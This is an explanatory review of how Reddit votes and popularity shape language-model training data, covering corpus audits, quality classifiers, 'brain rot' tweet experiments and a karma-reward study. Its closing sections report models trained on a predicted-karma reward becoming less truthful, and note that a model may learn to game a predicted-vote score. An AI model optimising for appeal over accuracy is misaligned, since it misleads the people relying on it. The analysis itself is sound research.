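Other users normally can't see who cast a Reddit vote, so voting does less for a person's image than sharing does. Readers annoyed by an article can also vote it down, but they can't lower its Facebook share count. Both features should make karma less favourable to outrage than shares are. But the browser study of Reddit users found that a vote often takes no more reading than a click, which gives the headline a great deal of influence.

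There is less direct evidence for Reddit. Watson and colleagues cite a study by Henn and Posegga, which found that news articles with more negative titles spread further on Reddit. In the comment research described earlier, strong emotion raised karma in some subreddits and lowered it in others. The most likely interpretation is that Reddit votes favour emotional articles in news and political forums, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from the Facebook or Twitter figures.

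### The audit of WebText and OpenWebText

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) examined what had passed the karma rule in WebText and its public copy, OpenWebText. It found only about 2.3 million documents in both, or 29 percent.

Perspective, an automatic tool, scored every document in OpenWebText and WebText from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Documents that scored at least 0.5 counted as toxic. They made up 2.1 percent of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000 documents) and 4.3 percent of WebText (roughly 340,000).

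WebText had twice the rate even though OpenAI had blocked links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. Both corpora used the same karma minimum, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the different dates or clean-up rules. But OpenWebText had more threats (5.5 percent against 4.2) and slightly more attacks on people's identity (5.5 against 5.0). Choices other than the karma minimum can clearly have a large effect on how toxic a corpus is.

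Gehman and colleagues then checked where the documents came from. News sites make up most of OpenWebText's top sources, and because the dataset lists its web addresses, they could match these sites with published ratings of factual reliability. Less reliable sites supplied fewer documents, but a larger share of those documents was toxic, with a correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxic share. WebText, GPT-2's training data, has no list of addresses, so they could trace only the documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 272,000 of these came from news sites with low or mixed reliability.

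The 272,000 documents are reported as at least 12 percent of the overlapping documents with a reliability rating. But 272,000 is also about 12 percent of all 2.3 million overlapping documents, including those that aren't news. If the percentage refers to the whole overlap, the share among rated news articles would be higher.

At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3 percent, came from links posted in subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined by the time of the audit. (Quarantine restricts access to a forum without closing it.) In GPT-2's training data, the researchers traced at least 63,000 such documents, including 40,000 from the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 from the banned r/WhiteRights. Documents from these forums were considerably more toxic than the rest.

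A page linked from a banned forum isn't necessarily hateful. Members of political subreddits also post ordinary news reports, and users may have posted the same page elsewhere. But 3 karma on r/WhiteRights meant that a few members liked the link, and their approval counted as much as anyone else's under the rule. Excluding such forums, as Ai2 did for the Reddit comments in Dolma, addresses this problem more directly than raising the vote minimum would.

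### What the figures can be compared with

The audit shows that toxic and unreliable pages passed the karma filter, but not that the filter raised their share, because Gehman and colleagues had no sample of unfiltered web pages scored in the same way. They compared their figures with other researchers' estimate that 0.1 to 3 percent of online content is abusive or toxic, and concluded that the corpora "merely reflect" natural rates. OpenWebText falls inside that range and WebText, at 4.3 percent, lies above it. But the estimate came from a different method and different material, so it can't settle whether 4.3 percent is high for web pages.

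They also tested a collection of novels and other books that had trained GPT-2's predecessor, and counted 9.1 percent of it as toxic. This rate is higher than the one for the web pages linked from Reddit, but the two are hard to compare because they scored the books one sentence at a time and the web pages as whole documents. A single insult can make a line of dialogue count as toxic, but would have little effect on the score of a long article.

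*Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) provides a rough baseline for unreliable news on Reddit. It counts links of any score in about 57,000 subreddits and finds 633,585 to unreliable news sites and 7,546,917 to reliable ones, so unreliable sites received 7.7 percent of these links. The audit's figure is higher, at 12 percent, but it includes sites of mixed reliability, and the two studies used different lists of sites, so the comparison can't show whether votes made the problem worse. One subreddit, r/OneAmericaNews, accounted for 54,138 of the unreliable links, and a karma minimum would have removed many of these if few people voted on them.

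Neither study measured sensationalism. A cheerful article about a miracle diet can be sensational without being rude. A careful report on hate speech may score as toxic because it quotes hate speech. Perspective also makes errors in scoring toxicity. Gehman and colleagues found that it tended to give higher scores to text that resembled African American English.

To estimate how much a weak filter should matter, suppose that half of all articles are negative and, for illustration, that the logarithm of share counts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With the advantage that Watson and colleagues measured for negative articles, about 56 percent of the top half of articles by shares would be negative, compared with about 64 percent of the top tenth and about 70 percent of the top hundredth. WebText's low karma minimum is closest to keeping the top half.

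Research on sharing therefore gives good reason to expect that selecting any corpus by score will shift it towards emotional articles, though only modestly in WebText. Facebook users may also prefer negative news more strongly than Reddit users do. A modest shift would be hard to detect in an audit without a control group, so the ordinary-looking toxicity figures don't settle whether one occurred.

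A direct test would be to rate pages linked from Reddit at every score, including those below 3, for toxicity, reliability and sensationalism. If the sensational share rose steadily with karma, the filter would be responsible for at least part of what the audit found. The unfiltered pages that OpenWebText2's builders planned to publish would suit this test.

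## How the score passes into automatic quality filters

A quality classifier can extend the influence of Reddit votes to pages that no Reddit user ever saw. Its standard for "good" text depends on its reference set, the examples its builders give it.

### How a quality classifier works

OpenAI built an influential classifier for GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, needed far more text than WebText contained, so they went back to Common Crawl, which OpenAI had rejected for GPT-2 a year earlier. They started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019.

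The reference set consisted of curated collections such as WebText, Wikipedia and books from the web, and the comparison set consisted of unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Nobody rated the texts individually. Every text in the reference set counted as good and every Common Crawl page as ordinary, even though some of those pages are excellent.

Next, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words. It used logistic regression, which gives each page the score

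$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots)}}$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the number of times each word appears on the page, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the weights of those words, and $b$ is a constant. Training raises the weights of words more common in the reference set and lowers those of words more common on ordinary pages. The score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the page came from the reference set.

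An ideal case makes it clearer what this score measures. With equal numbers of examples from both groups, a perfect classifier would give each kind of page the score

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}+p_{\text{web}}}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that kind's share of the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}$ its share of the web sample. A kind of page that is three times as common in the reference set scores 0.75. A kind that never appears there scores 0, however well written it is.

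The last step was to score every page and decide which to keep. Many later filters simply keep the top share, but Brown and colleagues left some room for chance. For each page, their program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones. It kept the page if the number was greater than $1-s$. With the software function they used, this works out as

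$$P(\text{keep})=(2-s)^{-\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 9. The filter always kept a page with a score of 1, but the chance of keeping a page fell to 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5, and 0.2 percent at 0. They chose this value to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText, so the upvoted links also determined how strict the filter was.

The filtered web text came to about 570 gigabytes, or 1.3 percent of the original volume, and made up 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix. An expanded version of WebText made up another 22 percent. More than four fifths of the mix had therefore either come from Reddit links or passed a filter built partly from them. Brown and colleagues thanked the people who had upvoted the content. They reported that the filter improved the model's predictions on other kinds of text, but gave no figures.

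Gao and colleagues filtered the Common Crawl portion of the Pile using only OpenWebText2 as the reference set. They had also tried using all of the Pile, but this made the filter less sensitive. To get the amount of text they needed, they set $\alpha$ to 3, which kept 23.9 percent of the pages. A page's chance of staying in this part of the corpus depended entirely on how closely it resembled pages whose links had at least 3 karma.

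### How a small preference can grow

Upvoted links differ from random web pages in many ways, most of which have little to do with votes. Reddit users post a lot of news stories and very few shop pages or privacy notices. A classifier cannot separate the differences caused by voting from those caused by users' choice of what to post.

In the earlier calculation, 56 percent of the top half of articles by shares were negative, compared with 50 percent of all articles. If a reference set had the same imbalance and differed from the web sample only in tone, a perfect classifier would, by the formulas above, give negative articles a score of 0.53 and other articles 0.47. A genre nine times as common among Reddit links as on the web would score 0.9, so differences in genre can easily outweigh differences in tone.

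Even so, a strict filter can exaggerate a small preference. In this example, the reference set has 27 percent more negative articles than other articles. OpenAI's rule would leave 43 percent more negative articles than others, and a filter that kept only the top tenth of pages by score would leave only negative articles. Real pages differ in many other ways, which would blur the effect.

### The GPT-3 filter and school newspapers

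Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested what OpenAI's filter favoured. They rebuilt the classifier from its published description. Their reference text was 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the book collection Books3, which they contrasted with 240 million words from Common Crawl. Upvoted links therefore supplied one third of the reference text. On new text, the classifier identified the right group 92 percent of the time.

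They then scored 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. All the newspapers used the same website template, and their students wrote about many of the same things, from sports to school events, so they could compare similar writing from very different places.

An article's topic made a large difference. The table gives results for 10,000 opinion pieces, with each effect estimated while holding the others constant. Each topic effect compares a piece entirely about that topic with one about food and restaurants.

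| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Trump and the presidential election | +35 |
| Sports | +25 |
| Music | +11 |
| Films | +6 |
| School and college | −4 |
| Christmas, clothes and holidays | −6 |
| Twice as many words | +9 |
| Uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |

A student's column about the election looks more like the reference set than a restaurant review does, but it is not necessarily better written. The largest sources in OpenWebText are the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times, and many of its links come from political and news subreddits. Wikipedia probably contributed to this resemblance too, since seven of the ten people mentioned most often there are US presidents.

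School newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also received higher scores. Across 968 schools, the average score rose by 1 point for each additional 17 percentage points of adults with a degree, and by the same amount for each doubling of home values. The model predicts that school papers in a fully urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than those in a rural county where the figures are 20 percent and $100,000. Together, the factors in the model explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

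Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with three other standards of quality. They scored about 9,900 articles from news sites rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from sites rated low, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the two distributions of scores differed by at most about 2 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since the earlier audit had found many pages from unreliable news sites among the upvoted links.

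For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human graders' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group scored about 69 points lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Essays with high and low marks differed by about 8 points. The travel question tended to bring out personal stories, which are rare in news reports and encyclopedias.

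Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even lower than a collection of amateur fiction. A measure of writing quality should agree at least moderately with some standards such as prizes and exam marks, but the filter's scores hardly did. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that these standards have biases of their own.

These results cannot be attributed to Reddit votes alone. Two thirds of the reference set came from books and Wikipedia, and Gururangan and colleagues did not repeat the tests with individual sources removed. The lower scores for "I" and "you" may be due more to Wikipedia, which avoids both words, than to Reddit votes. To isolate the effect of the votes, a researcher could train a classifier to distinguish Reddit links with at least 3 karma from Reddit links with less, instead of from random web pages. Both groups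 would then contain only pages that Reddit users chose to post.

### Changing the examples

Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered text, so their study cannot show whether filtering this way helps or harms a model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared reference sets by their effect on trained models. The researchers applied each classifier to the same pool of cleaned web pages, kept the top-scoring tenth, and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 138 billion tokens of that text. The rest of the training was identical for every model.

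Li and colleagues' best reference set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI models, with posts from ELI5, the subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. From ELI5, they took questions with a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and paired each with its highest-scoring answer if that answer had at least 5 karma. They broke ties by choosing the longer answer. This method combines ranking selection within each discussion with threshold selection across all of them.

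The table shows the models' scores on two measures. Core is an average over 22 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where guessing gives about 25.

| Reference set | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
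| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

Only one of the four classifiers produced a better Core score than using no classifier. Filtering for pages that resembled upvoted Reddit links lowered the score by 3.6 points. The pool was already free of most spam and duplicates, so this doesn't show that such a filter is worse than no filter on the raw web. Li and colleagues also could not fully explore how much results vary between identical runs, so the 1-point gap between Wikipedia and OpenWebText2 may be chance, but the gap of more than 6 points between OpenWebText2 and the best classifier probably is not.

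Votes helped to select the examples in both the best and the worst reference sets, which differ mainly in the kind of text they contain. OpenWebText2 contains mostly articles, while the winning set contains questions and instructions followed by direct answers. Many of the tests also consist of questions, which may favour a model trained on more text in this form. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because removing passages from the corpus that matched the MMLU or HellaSwag tests did not lower the scores on either.

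The comparison does not show whether the karma rule helped. Li and colleagues report no result for ELI5 without OpenHermes, or the reverse. They also do not compare the top answers in ELI5 with poorly rated answers to the same questions. If both kinds of answer produced equally good filters, the votes would add nothing, and the benefit would come from the subreddit's format and subject matter. A classifier trained on word counts might well treat the two much the same, since good and bad explanations of why the sky is blue use many of the same words.

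### The words that raise a page's score

In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated how strongly each word pushes the DataComp-LM classifier towards labelling a page "good" or "ordinary". The classifier uses fastText, a simple program that turns each word into a short list of numbers and combines these lists into a score. Both steps are linear, which made the calculation possible.

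"Why" had the strongest positive influence of any word, at 672, followed by "Answer:" at 620. "Question:", "Generate", "assistant.", "AI" and "ELI5" also ranked high. "ELI5" presumably came from the Reddit half of the reference set, and "assistant." and "AI" probably came from the instructions in OpenHermes. Words such as "Comment" and "Posted", which are typical of the labels around blog and forum posts, had a strong negative influence. The builders had left those labels out of the ELI5 examples.

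None of these words is strong evidence of writing quality. A clear essay that explains the tides without using "why" would score slightly lower for that word than a muddled page headed "Why are there tides?" The classifier also uses pairs of neighbouring words, which Li and colleagues found raised the Core score from 40.0 to 41.0, but pairs are far too short to show whether an argument is coherent.

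Shum and colleagues measured each site's share of the selected text, and the sites that gained most fit this pattern. Physics Forums, a discussion site, came first with 0.59 percent, up from no more than 0.06 percent in a random sample. Reddit itself supplied 0.53 percent, and four Stack Exchange sites also ranked in the top 15. No newspaper did, although the random sample's top 15 included the Guardian, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The selected pages were also shorter, averaging about 2,500 characters instead of 3,500.

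The GPT-3 filter favoured writing that resembled news, while the newer filter favoured very different pages, even though both used Reddit votes. Several sites that gained from the newer filter let their users vote, but the classifier can't use those votes when it scores a page, so a discussion with a good answer and several bad ones can enter the corpus whole.

The filter still improves models. In tests by Shum and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 31.2 percent across seven benchmarks when trained on text chosen by this classifier, compared with 28.1 percent when trained on randomly chosen text. Training on text chosen by their own classifier raised the average to 33.4 percent. That classifier's positive examples were pages on which stronger models made consistently better predictions than weaker ones, so it needed neither votes nor hand-picked good text.

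### When stricter filtering does harm

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao, the first author of the Pile, tested whether a corpus improves as its filter becomes stricter. He used a classifier with OpenWebText2 as its reference set and applied OpenAI's keep rule at six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41 and 93 percent of Common Crawl. At each level, he collected 40 gigabytes of text and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on it, so the models differed in the choice of text but not in its amount.

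Average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tests showed no clear trend, but the strictest filter almost never produced the best model, and the best strictness varied from test to test. Accuracy dropped especially suddenly on PubmedQA, a test of questions about medical research.

Gao explains the decline with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Pages with extremely high scores may share superficial features with the reference set rather than being good. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the score has even a weak positive correlation with quality across all pages, as in the earlier bell-curve calculation, stricter selection should bring smaller gains than hoped but should not make the average page worse.

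In a second experiment, Gao measured how much of each filtered corpus resembled books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60 percent of the web pages, then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even sooner. If the filter had favoured good writing in general, both shares should have risen, because junk pages look nothing like books or medical abstracts. A model needs many kinds of text, and these results suggest that a strict filter can also remove whole kinds even when the pages it keeps are good.

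The results from DataComp-LM agree with this for OpenWebText2. With it as the reference set, keeping the top 10 percent produced a worse model than using no classifier. With OpenHermes and ELI5 as the reference set, however, stricter filtering helped. The Core score rose from 38.7 when Li and colleagues kept the top 20 percent to 39.8 at 15 percent and 41.0 at 10 percent. The harm therefore depends on what the filter selects for as well as how strict it is. Li and colleagues did not report stricter cuts for this reference set in that comparison, so filtering further may lower the score.

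Gao's models were small by today's standards, and he tested only one classifier. He pointed out that OpenAI filtered more strictly than he did at any setting, discarding about 98.7 percent of its raw text for GPT-3. That doesn't prove OpenAI filtered too much, because it used a different reference set and later added books and Wikipedia, which would have replaced some of what the filter removed.

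### The filter in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use the DataComp-LM filter, though several have made it less strict or combined it with others. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) at IBM used the classifier unchanged in *GneissWeb* and added a second one. The second classifier's positive examples were mostly textbooks, stories and articles written by an AI model, along with pages that another model had rated as educational. They criticised datasets that rely on a single classifier and discard about 90 percent of the text, because too little may remain for the first stage of training. Their combined filters kept about 10 trillion of 15 trillion tokens.

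*Olmo 3* used the same two sources of positive examples and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. The developers sorted the web pages into 24 topics and ranked them by score within each topic. An article about food was ranked only against other articles about food, which should remove most of the advantage that political subjects had under the GPT-3 filter. The developers dropped the bottom 40 percent by quality and repeated the best text up to seven times, instead of simply keeping or dropping each page. The selected web pages made up 76 percent of the training mix.

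Other projects have used the filter as a baseline. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tested a classifier trained on OpenHermes and ELI5 against one trained on the highest-scoring part of its own data. *FLUX* (2026) compared its method with the DataComp-LM pipeline and criticized keeping or discarding whole documents, because this loses good passages on otherwise messy pages. In *Spokes* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues started with text that had already passed through the DataComp-LM pipeline. Selecting from it for both variety and quality worked better than selecting for quality alone.

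As the filter spread, descriptions of it sometimes treated votes as a measure of quality, as had already happened with WebText. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that karma chose the ELI5 answers, but describes the reference set as mostly "high-quality" text. The tests in DataComp-LM support a narrower claim, that models trained on pages resembling this mixture of questions, instructions and answers get better test scores.

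Newer classifiers are beginning to overtake the DataComp-LM classifier. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection used it as the baseline for the classifier behind its Beam model, which was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training on text chosen by the DataComp-LM classifier would take 35 percent more computing to reach the same prediction error as training on text chosen by Reflection's classifier.

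## What training on popular text does to a model

Researchers have tested how popularity affects a model by training finished models further on text that people did or did not react to, then comparing the results. This method is called continual pretraining, and in it the model goes on predicting the next word in new text. Developers mostly use it to bring a model up to date. For example, in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers updated six open models with newer web pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value. Developers wouldn't normally update a model with only tweets, but doing so makes the effect of tweets easier to see.

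### Two ways to choose junk

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether trivial social-media text does lasting damage to a model. The October 2026 revision, subtitled a pilot study, adds several control experiments and changes some of the figures.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* used a sample of one million tweets from 2021 to 2023. The sample came from *twitter100m_tweets*, which its uploader, enryu43 (2023), created on April 30, 2023. According to the *Dataset Card for "twitter100m_tweets"*, the full collection holds about 88 million tweets, with counts of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The first version of the paper mistakenly dated the collection to 2010.

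Xing and colleagues defined junk in two ways, each with its own control group. The first definition was based on engagement. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions, which put them in about the top 3 percent for popularity. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions.

The second definition was based on content. The AI model GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets as junk if they contained material such as conspiracy theories, clickbait or shallow lifestyle content, and as high-quality if they were accurate, thoughtful or educational. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76 percent of the time. Calling every tweet high-quality would have matched the annotators a little over 60 percent of the time, by the counts in the first version, so the labels are useful but rough.

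The two definitions select quite different tweets. The first version reports a correlation of 0.065 between a tweet's popularity and its quality label, and 0.463 between its length and the label. The earlier bell-curve table assumed a correlation of 0.3 between score and writing quality. At 0.065, keeping the most popular tenth of tweets would raise average quality by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

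Each set held about 1.22 million tokens, and Xing and colleagues trained each model on its set three times. They then trained the models on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, because continual pretraining had made the models worse at following instructions.

### What happened to the four models

The table shows scores for four models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters (B). The first score in each cell is from training on the control tweets, and the second is from training on the junk. The reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, is a set of school science questions that the models had to answer step by step. In the long-text test, RULER, a model has to find and combine details scattered through about 4,000 tokens.

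| Model | Reasoning, chosen by engagement | Reasoning, chosen by content | Long text, chosen by engagement | Long text, chosen by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 76.6 → 67.7 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 93.8 → 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 88.6 → 86.0 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 93.6 → 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 41.3 → 41.0 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 74.4 → 71.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 90.4 → 89.7 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 95.4 → 95.3 |

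Models trained on junk tweets did worse than their controls in all 16 comparisons, and the gap was always larger when the junk was chosen by engagement rather than content. On average, engagement junk lowered reasoning scores by 7.5 points and content junk by 3.1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the engagement groups came from opposite extremes of both popularity and length, while the content groups came from a simple two-way split.

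The paper's best-known figures come from Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models tested. Its reasoning score fell from 72.1 to 57.2, and its score on a RULER task that involves listing the most common words in a long text fell from 83.7 to 52.3. Qwen3 4B's score on the same RULER task fell only from 99.7 to 99.1.

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on mixtures of engagement junk and control tweets. Its reasoning score was 71.2 with 20 percent junk, less than a point below the control, then 69.3 with 50 percent and 64.1 with 80 percent. Its score on the common-words task held up with 20 percent junk but fell to 61.8 with 50 percent. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated sources make up about 17 percent of the Pile. Popular tweets would be a small part of that, so these results give little reason to fear the amount of such text in an ordinary corpus. The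 risk is greater when a model is updated on a narrow dataset made up mostly of popular posts.

### How much of the damage comes from popularity

Long tweets that nobody reacted to are an unusual baseline. For the revision, Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on two more sets of the same size, one of random tweets and one from C4, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages. The last column shows how readily the model complied with harmful requests in AdvBench, a safety test. Higher scores are worse.

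| Llama 3 8B after training on | Reasoning | Long text | Harmful-request risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long tweets without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Nothing further | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

The model lost 10.6 points on reasoning after training on ordinary web pages (C4), about half of the 20 points it lost after training on short, popular tweets. Continual pretraining of this kind evidently does some harm whatever the text. Measured against random tweets or C4, the extra loss from short, popular tweets is about 9.5 points instead of 14.9, which is still substantial. Training on random tweets alone did most of the damage to performance on long texts, probably because most tweets are short.

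To separate popularity from length, Xing and colleagues ran the comparison again, selecting tweets by one criterion at a time. Llama's reasoning score was 70.7 after training on tweets with no reactions and 54.1 after training on tweets with more than 500, whatever their length. That 16.6-point gap is larger than the 10-point gap between long and short tweets. Length mattered more than popularity on the long-text test, where the gaps were 16.9 and 13.7 points, and much more for safety, where short tweets raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular tweets raised it by 6.4.

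The popularity-only result is the most relevant one for choosing articles, because popular articles aren't usually short. It suggests that reactions tell us something about how a text affects a model that length and the AI's quality label don't. But the result comes from one model, and popular tweets differ from ignored ones in more than appeal. For example, they tend to come from well-known accounts and may cover different subjects.

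Xing and colleagues checked whether simpler features of the text could explain the gap. Repetition doesn't explain it, because the control set for engagement had more duplicates than the junk (14.1 percent against 5.1 percent), and the variety of words was about the same in both. The popular tweets were more negative, scoring 0.175 on an automatic measure of negative sentiment against 0.058 for the control, which fits the research on sharing. However, the tweets that GPT-4o-mini labelled as junk were less negative on average than those it labelled as high-quality, and they also lowered reasoning scores. It is still unknown why popular tweets do more harm.

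### Safety and personality

The safety results are weaker evidence against popular text. Training on the control tweets or on C4 also made Llama more willing to help with harmful requests. When tweets were chosen by content, the risk score was nearly the same after junk (84.4) as after the high-quality control (83.8). For Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were also close when tweets were chosen by engagement, at 44.4 after junk and 43.2 after the control.

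Xing and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, because Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking amplified anger. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 before training to 39.7 after the control tweets and 75.7 after the popular ones. No other model scored above 12.2 after the popular tweets, and Qwen3 4B fell from 21.5 to 2.1. The claim that popular text gives models "dark traits" therefore depends heavily on Llama's results. Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

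### Skipped reasoning and incomplete repair

After training on short, popular tweets, Llama got 501 of the 1,172 reasoning questions wrong. An automatic check by GPT-4o-mini found that 75 percent of these errors were answers given without any reasoning, compared with 30 percent of the 402 errors Llama made after training on short tweets of any popularity. When the test did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, the gap between junk and control was 4.6 points. Much of the larger loss when it did ask seems to come from answering without reasoning rather than from forgetting science.

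A habit should be easier to correct than lost knowledge, so Xing and colleagues tried several repairs. Asking the damaged model to criticise and revise its own answers made it skip fewer steps but get more answers wrong. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds the damaged model skipped steps about as rarely as the original. But GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, was also correcting facts and logic, so this doesn't prove that the damaged model had kept its original ability.

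Further training helped only partly. The largest repair used 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original in reasoning, compared with about 20 before repair, and 9 points below it on long texts, compared with about 23. Training on more control tweets helped less.

The evidence doesn't fully support Xing and colleagues' conclusion that the damage is deeply internalised. They compared the repaired models with the original Llama, but training on C4 alone had already lowered reasoning scores by more than 10 points. They also used general instructions from 2023 as the repair data. Training on worked solutions to reasoning problems would better test whether the model could learn to reason through problems again.

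### From tweets to articles

Each set of tweets in the experiments was tiny, about one five-millionth the size of the corpus for *Olmo 3*. So little text could change a model because it came last in training and each adjustment to the model was large. When Xing and colleagues made each adjustment to Llama ten times smaller, the gap on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the gap on science questions without step-by-step reasoning hardly changed, from 4.6 to 4.1.

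The four models are small and now dated. If Qwen3 4B is typical, newer models are less sensitive to this training. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B on the popular tweets, and its ARC-Challenge score fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They compared it only with the original model, so we can't tell whether the tweets caused the drop or any further training would have.

They warn that the results may not apply to other platforms, such as Reddit, which has longer arguments and explanations. Some evidence already suggests that Reddit may differ, since DataComp-LM's best filter was trained partly on top-voted Reddit answers. Choosing popular text may therefore do harm on one site and little or none on another. A researcher could test this for articles by training the same model on widely shared articles and on rarely shared ones, matched for length, subject and publisher.

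### Rewarding popularity instead of selecting for it

Selection chooses among texts that already exist, and the model learns to imitate them. With a reward, the model writes its own text, another program scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

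where $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of writing the text $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A small $\beta$ lets the reward change the model more.

In the bell-curve example, a reward can shift a model more than selection can. If the reward is the engagement score, measured in standard deviations, the average score rises by $1/\beta$, and any trait whose correlation with the score is $r$ rises by $r/\beta$. Selection follows a similar rule, but its effect grows slowly as fewer texts are kept. Keeping one text in a million raises the average score by only about 5 standard deviations. A reward with $\beta=0.2$ produces the same rise without a million texts to choose from.

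The correlation $r$ has the same effect in both methods. If false but appealing statements tend to get votes, both methods favour them. A reward carries an extra risk because a program, not people, scores what the model writes by predicting votes. The model may learn to write text that gets a high predicted score but that people would not like.

### Training for predicted karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained models to write what Reddit users would upvote. They collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits and counted a comment as successful if it had at least 40 percent as much karma as the comment it answered. They trained a small Llama model to predict success from the conversation alone, and it was right 71 percent of the time. They then used its estimated probability of success as the reward for six other models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters.

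Scott and Roberts trained each model with the reward in two experiments. In one, the models responded to Reddit conversations. In the other, they responded to ordinary chatbot conversations from UltraChat, so Reddit could influence them only through the reward. With the penalty weight of 0.5, the formula above implies that training could increase the probability of a response certain to succeed, relative to one certain to fail, by a factor of at most about 7.4.

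Humour recognition improved only slightly in all six models, by an average of about 1 point with chatbot conversations and 1.5 with Reddit ones. Every score was between 48.9 and 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent that guessing would achieve on a balanced yes-or-no test.

All six models scored lower on truthfulness after training with the chatbot conversations. Scott and Roberts measured this with TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to draw out common misconceptions. Falcon 7B, for example, fell from −21.6 to −35.1, on a scale where higher is better. Because the models had seen no Reddit text during this training, Scott and Roberts conclude that the problem lies in the reward itself.

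That conclusion is plausible, but the results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a loss of factuality in every condition, but with Reddit conversations, three models became less truthful and the three Pythia models became more truthful. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell in all twelve cases, though by no more than 1 point with chatbot conversations. Scott and Roberts take this small drop as a sign that the models had not simply lost knowledge. Training the same models with a reward unrelated to karma would be a stronger check, because if truthfulness fell just as far, popularity would not be the cause.

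The reward did not make the models ruder. With chatbot conversations, the toxicity of their writing fell in five of the six models and hardly changed in the other. With Reddit conversations, it rose in three and fell in three. Karma may therefore reward writing that is pleasant but careless with facts, a problem that a toxicity filter would miss.

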